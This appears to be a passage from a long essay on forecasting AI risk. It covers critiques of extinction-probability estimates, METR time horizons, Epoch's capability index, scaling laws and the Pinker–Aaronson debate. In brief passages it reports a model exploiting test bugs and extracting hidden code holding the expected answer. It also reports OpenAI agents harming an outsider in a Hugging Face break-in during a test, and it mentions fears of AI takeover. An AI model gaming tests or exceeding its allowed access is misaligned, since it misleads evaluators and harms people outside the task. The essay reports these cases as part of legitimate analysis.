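|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written reasons were mostly stories. In one, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the Earth to make computers run faster. In another, an AI looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they deny that it draws on knowledge other people lack.

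### Would a good record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past successes can't support an unexplained estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, because extinction is so unlike anything forecasters have been right about. They compare this to trusting someone to predict alien landings because they predict elections well. Nobody could check the estimate in time either. Some tournaments instead reward forecasters for predicting each other's answers, which worked well for the effects of Covid policies. But if there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict the others' answers is to repeat the last published median.

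They also argue that scoring hardly punishes people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters with perfect knowledge of the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G never goes below a floor of $\epsilon = 0.01$. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what actually happened receives $\ln p$. G's floor matters for only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, so G loses on average about

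$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{4} = 0.000025$$

per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by several tenths. By their estimate, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to show that F is better. With another common score, based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such a habit from results, because their two forecasters answer different questions, very few of which concern rare events. Suppose G gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unconnected events that each have a true chance of one in a million. If G were right, the chance that none of them happened would be only $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. Almost certainly none will happen, so G's habit will be fairly plain. The difficulty with elections and aliens remains, however, because a forecaster who is careful about lightning strikes may not be careful about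 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates of extinction risk are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, though nobody knows how large the effect is. They also say that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report figures near the top of their range, since anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad score. But a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505 per cent. That is also the right probability to use for a bet, so the rule doesn't inflate the estimate. They concede in a footnote that the rule rewards the average.

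### Why the estimates differ so much

In one survey, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tries to explain such ranges in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. One reason is that nothing limits the error. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but a tiny probability has no such lower limit.

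Estimates of the risk from AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of the two medians must therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 700. Trained forecasters might be more consistent, but the experiment is a strong reason to ignore surveys of the public on this question.

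People can also overestimate a small risk because they want to sound modest. titotal imagines asking a friend about the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure of anything, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

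Breaking a prediction into steps can make the estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He counted six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him even odds at each, and $0.5^6$ is a little under 2 per cent. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, and Trump won the nomination. Estimates of AI risk often multiply the chances of several steps in the same way, such as that somebody builds strong AI, that it pursues harmful aims, and that people fail to stop it. If a forecaster's estimate for each of six steps is half the true chance, the final estimate is 64 times too low.

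Even good data may not make estimates of extinction risk reliable. Researchers who catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years found that the number of deaths closely followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack with at least $x$ deaths falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$. titotal extrapolated this to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but he advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. Over those seven, raising $a$ by 1 makes the estimate ten million times smaller, and the researchers found that $a$ had changed by more than 1 during the 50 years.

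titotal adds that people copy one another. If a respected thinker says 5 per cent, others settle near 5 per cent, and their agreement then looks like independent support. He concludes that the estimates confuse more than they inform. That is fair as a verdict on the exact figures. But some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, so nobody can correct for them by simply assuming a lower risk.

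### From a number to a law

These errors matter more because people use the results in calculations. A common way to choose between policies is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1 per cent chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance comes to 800,000. The first estimate could justify stopping AI development altogether, but nobody can show that it is more accurate than the second. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes even a minuscule probability of extinction outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

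Officials might not use risk estimates in any calculation. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A minister considering a licensing law also needs to know how far it would lower the probability of extinction, and a forecast of that probability doesn't show this. One reader of their essay pointed out that the risk from asteroids has a natural baseline, which is the risk if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist if people did nothing. Companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so a forecast of 5 per cent includes the effect of some unstated amount of safety work.

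Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government forbids companies to release models for anyone to download and modify, it owes those companies an explanation, and one forecaster's hunch is not enough. Reasonable people dispute the grounds of many ordinary laws, so the principle can't require everyone to agree, only that the government give a public reason. A government could do this without estimating the probability of extinction, for example by pointing to a test in which a model escaped its controls.

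### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little until nearly 40 years later, once they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and retrained their workers. AI had a similar start. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American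 adults were using generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Radiology shows how AI's effects can differ from what its abilities suggest. According to Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would obviously overtake them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

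Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its makers or users, a "speculative risk", because the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements all but ruled out an impact. By contrast, no observation would show that the risk of nuclear war is zero. The asteroid example supports investigating speculative risks rather than ignoring them. Astronomers took the 2 per cent seriously enough to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty about AI. With YR4, though, astronomers knew which measurements to make and how long they had.

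*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, reduces their thesis to a prediction that nobody will quickly develop AI so general and capable that it stops behaving like earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it would be cheaper not to. It also gives two reasons AI might spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a capable AI might adapt itself to existing jobs. A few firms that ignore the usual caution could also outcompete the rest.

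Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and narrowed the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that emotional dependence on chatbots surprised most observers. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly. At that point they applied the thesis even to AI that improves its own design, because they thought most limits on its power lie outside the machine.

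By July 2026 the claim was conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he still denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a government that wants to know whether such a break is coming.

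Narayanan and Kapoor have held their position on policy. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers a writer who accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to such measures: they tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, they burden people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal process of government. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm. As the legal review site Jotwell notes, their argument leaves room for laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

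Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and that slow adoption gives society time to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this thesis badly in one respect, because it happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the technology. Slow adoption did not stop the company developing it from harming an outsider.

### Does the uncertainty favour caution or restraint?

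Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and different readers will interpret the word differently. Forecasts of one-off events can also be useful. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some commentators were still arguing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could draw on many earlier wars between neighbours, and they found out within weeks whether Russia would invade. People forecasting extinction by AI have neither advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can give probabilities to unique events, and say only that the estimates for extinction by AI are too poor to guide policy.

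A better defence is that numbers expose what people expect to see along the way. Suppose that one person puts extinction by AI at 10 per cent, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that an AI-assisted attack will first shut down the American power grid for a day. Another puts extinction at 1 in 10,000 and the attack at 1 per cent. If $X$ is extinction and $E$ is the attack, the laws of probability require that

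$$P(X\mid E)\le \frac{P(X)}{P(E)}.$$

After such an attack, the worried person could raise their estimate to at most 12.5 per cent and remain consistent, while the sceptic could raise theirs a hundredfold, to as much as 1 per cent. Only the sceptic would be surprised by the attack. The essay's criticism doesn't apply to this use of probabilities, which doesn't depend on either starting figure being right.

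Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts about milestones if the milestones are meaningful. In 2024 the Metaculus forecast put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question defined parity by performance in exams on mathematics, physics and computer science.

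The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from another reader, who asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. They say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. But this requires them to judge the size and direction of a risk that they say nobody can estimate. They argue, sensibly, that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single failure could then affect everyone. Still, these are qualitative arguments about a future nobody has seen, much like the reasons the tournament's forecasters wrote down.

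The 2025 essay has a related weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. So they use electricity as a reference class for how AI will spread, but they allow no reference class for how it might end in disaster. This difference is partly defensible, because many technologies have spread through economies and none has caused human extinction. But the two sides dispute whether strong AI belongs in the same class as electricity, and the history of electricity can't settle that.

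The best answer from people who hold this view is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and it counts heavily against a law justified only by an estimate of the probability of extinction. But it has no bearing on how large the danger is, and it is weaker when one company's experiment can injure people who never agreed to it.

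Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their critical reader accepted this but asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor partly met this request. They admitted that some measures they favour, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advised governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

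## The view that rising capability curves justify concern

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters for past cases. People who hold this view think the earlier points on a capability curve, which is any graph of measured AI ability over time, are such cases. If an ability has risen steadily for years, it will probably keep rising for a while, and forecasters can predict this without knowing what causes the rise.

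Alexander argues this way in his letter to Pinker. The language model GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, because models had kept improving as they grew, and GPT-4 did. He accepts that the improvement will level off one day, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below human ability.

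If the limit on AI capability could be anywhere, it would be unlikely to fall between the level of today's models and that of people, and less likely still as that gap narrows. A limit there would be less surprising if models that learn from human writing could never get far beyond the people who wrote it.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that gives a rough idea of how long "a while" might be. Assume that today is a random moment in the whole life of a trend. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that is $T$ years old will last at least $t$ more years if that share is no more than $T/(T+t)$, so

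$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years})=\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

The most famous AI curve starts in 2019, so it is about seven years old. Gott's rule gives it an 88 per cent chance of lasting another year, 78 per cent for two years and 26 per cent for twenty. The rule uses only the curve's age, so anyone with knowledge of AI, such as how much more money investors will spend, should adjust the figures. Still, it shows why a steady trend supports a forecast for next year much better than one for 2046.

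### From coal to computer chips

The historian Henry Adams made an early forecast of this kind. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from an estimate that coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840, announced a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

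In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that it would keep doubling. He later revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, his "law" held up for more than 50 years. Moore could not have known which inventions would keep shrinking the components, and engineers replaced their methods many times. His success is the best historical support for extending a curve without knowing the mechanism behind it.

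Vinge and Kurzweil both modelled their forecasts on Moore's law. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge added that he expected machines that design better machines, and competition to have them first, to drive progress. Kurzweil extended the curve backwards as well as forwards, plotting the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, the origin of life, the evolution of brains and the invention of technology on one rising line of complexity. That line is much weaker evidence than Moore's, because Kurzweil had to choose which events to plot, whereas anyone can count the components on a chip.

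Adams measured energy and Moore measured hardware, but none of these curves measured what a machine could do. To predict a thinking machine from the number of components, a forecaster also had to guess how much computing a mind needs and assume that somebody would find the right program. The curves people cite today come closer to measuring ability.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the method:

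1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
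3. It gives a model tools and the same instructions, and runs it six to eight times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from certain success to certain failure as the logarithm of task length increases.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve passes 50 and 80 per cent.

If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the fitted chance of success is

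$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Those two readings determine the whole curve. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so $(289/27)^b=4$, which gives $b\approx0.585$. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-0.585}$, or about two-thirds. The curve gives these chances:

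| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

On this curve, Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It fails one half-hour task in five but completes more than one week-long task in five. The figures for the shortest and longest tasks are much less certain than those in the middle, because METR had few very long tasks and says it would need many more very short ones to measure 99 per cent reliability. For an employer who can't check the work, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time (27 minutes) matters more than the length at which it succeeds half the time (289 minutes).

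A 50 per cent success rate also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, by how long they take people. Newspapers often misreport it as the time for which a model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already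 knew the project might need much less time.

### How the horizon has grown

METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and its estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11 per cent, to about 320 minutes.

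These are the horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives for successive leading models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By the time of Opus 4.6, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden code containing the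 expected answer.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which fits the earlier trend, though the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR also added some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models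 did worse on these.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, so models' early progress through that range was easier than it looks on the graph.

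METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR has not adopted an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. As the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis showed, data from before a slowdown can't show where the curve will level off.

### How Epoch puts different tests on one scale

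The time horizon mostly covers software work. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It can't average the percentages, because 40 per cent on a hard test may show more ability than 60 per cent on an easy one. Old models also have no scores on the newest tests, and new models get almost everything right on the oldest.

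Epoch solves this in much the same way as examiners who compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then looks for the values of all these numbers that best reproduce the known scores.

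Suppose an easy test has difficulty 120 and a hard one 150, and $a_b$ is 0.1 for both. A model with capability 130 should score 73 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one. A model with capability 150 should score 95 and 50 per cent. The results of models that took both tests show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent, the formula gives it a capability of 160, and Epoch can compare it with models that took only the easy test.

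The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nothing in the formula marks human ability, so a rising index shows that models are improving but not how far they are from human level.

On its index, Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. With the slope of 0.1 used above, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of a right answer by about four, which would take a model from 20 per cent to 50 per cent on the same test in a year.

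The index may be rising faster at Anthropic. METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. The researchers estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the acceleration is less clear from public models alone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of this.

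### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power behind it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022. For a model with $N$ weights that trains on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words), they found an average error of about

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

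The error is the same $-\ln p$ that training reduces, where $p$ is the model's probability for the right token. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little data. (Researchers at Epoch later refitted some of the data and got different constants, but kept the same form.)

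Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the data needs a hundred times the computing power. The last column below converts the average error $L$ back to a typical probability, $e^{-L}$.

| Weights | Tokens | Relative computing power | Predicted error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 14% |
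| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 16% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 17% |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 18% |

Engineers can fit a formula to the errors of small, cheap models and use it to predict the error of a large one before training it. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This is the most precise forecast that supporters of the view can cite, and it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

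It is also the furthest from what people want to know, because the formula gives a model's average error on text but not which tasks the model will be able to do. Small falls in error, like those in the table, have accompanied large gains in ability. One reason may be that most words are easy to guess, so much of the remaining improvement comes from hard ones, such as the result of a long calculation. The formula also contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants one must predict how much computing power companies will buy.

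Alexander thinks that a model's intelligence depends on its size and training data much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons, and that one law might eventually cover both. He calls this idea speculative. His argument relies only on the observation that each generation of models has been better than the last, and on the expectation that the same process will produce the next few.

### How to extend the curve

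If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $\tau$ months, the time it takes to reach $H_1$ is

$$\tau\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}.$$

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 takes $\log_2(167/12)\approx3.8$ doublings. The date depends on which doubling time one believes:

| Doubling time | Months after February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January estimate since 2024) | 11 | January 2027 |
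| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 |
| 207 days (close to the pace since 2019) | 26 | April 2028 |

If progress were less than half as fast, the result would come only 15 months later, so people who expect the trend to continue worry less about its exact slope than outsiders might think.

The starting point is uncertain too. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, horizons would have reached a working month by June 2026 at the fastest pace. If it had a horizon of 5.3 hours, they would take until December 2028 at the slowest pace. METR's November results rule out the early end of that range, since the best models had reached only about a week. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in November 2027 if it doubled every 207 days. By Gott's rule, the trend has roughly a 90% chance of lasting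 that long.

All these dates are for a 50 per cent chance of success. For Opus 4.5, the 80 per cent horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than the 50 per cent one. If that gap stays the same, models will reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks about 10 months after they reach 50 per cent at the fastest of the three paces, and 23 months after at the slowest. An employer might have to wait until late 2029 for a model that could do a month's programming with 80 per cent reliability.

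*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a real forecast of this sort. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the pace might have picked up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she considered the forecast much too low. The working-week horizon reported in November is close to the top of her range, although it was measured on a different set of tasks.

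### From rising curves to preparation

A capability curve predicts only ability, so the case for concern needs some further steps:

1. AI has a substantial chance of matching people at nearly all mental work within years or a few decades.
2. A machine with that ability could do great harm, either because somebody misused it or because of how it chose to act.
3. Nobody can yet show that it wouldn't.
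4. Useful precautions take years to put in place, so governments and companies should start before they are sure.

The curves support only the first step of the argument, and only if progress on the measured tasks carries over to other mental work. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the second, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outsider even though their abilities were well short of strong AI. The argument doesn't depend on estimating the probability of extinction, so most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to such estimates don't affect it. Their principle that governments owe people a public reason for restricting them still applies, especially to burdensome restrictions.

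In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger thezvi argues that the more capable people expect AI to become, the more they should want done to prepare. Those who expect AI to become much more capable while remaining a tool should already want more safety research, tests of the models that companies use internally, outside audits and legal liability for harm. They should also want governments to lay the groundwork for slowing development in case it is needed. He thinks these measures would do a lot of good and impose little burden. People who expect machines to surpass them at almost everything have reason to go further and accept serious sacrifices, and some of them want an international pause in the most advanced development. The first group of measures may be more burdensome than he suggests, since audits and liability weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. But they are a much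 smaller burden than a pause, so justifying them requires much less certainty about the future.

Some well-known figures now predict more than the curves support. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in late 2026 that he expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively" implies extreme superintelligence within a year. An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up its own development, so that the horizon doubles in less and less time instead of every four months. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and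 that nobody should treat them as inevitable.

The more careful advocates don't predict a date or claim certainty. One example is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as descriptions of situations to prepare for, just as military planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks without help.

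By METR's measure, that event may be close, since two working weeks come to 80 hours, one doubling above the horizon reported in November. Companies' records of their own work suggest a longer wait. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is large and growing.

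## Whether the curves measure general intelligence

Capability curves come from tests, which cover only part of what people do with their minds. Anyone who uses the curves to forecast strong AI has to assume that the untested abilities are rising too. Pinker rejects that assumption because he thinks intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, so a curve has no single quantity to measure. He and Alexander have argued about this since 2022.

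### Pinker's case against a single quantity

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and may be stupid under different rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to produce "better and better gadgets" rather than one machine that is good at everything, because people who buy a self-driving car, for example, don't care whether it could also babysit.

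In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which followed a month later, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, but each relies on its own technology, and nobody built them by scaling up a general "superpower". In a 2023 interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023*, he said that people would "probably always" have devices that beat them at some challenges and not at others. He repeated the argument in his September 2026 open letter and added that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

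Pinker also separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the human mind works like a language model, and what language models can do. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks fairly well after three years. This is good evidence that children learn in some other way, but it has little bearing on what models can do, since, as Pinker says, aeroplanes outperform birds without working like them.

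Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. Together with similar copies of other great thinkers, it would soon do most of the world's important intellectual work.

Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance didn't extend to many subjects, such as world government. He also argued that speed does little for a search through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their length. If a theory is a string of binary digits, each extra digit doubles the number of candidates. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore lets a blind search reach theories only ten digits longer, since $2^{10}\approx 1{,}000$. Aaronson answered that the imagined machine doesn't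 search blindly, because it already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts. This answers Pinker's objection about search. Pinker also pointed out that somebody still has to build the particle accelerators and run the clinical trials. That limits how fast a superintelligence could do science, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

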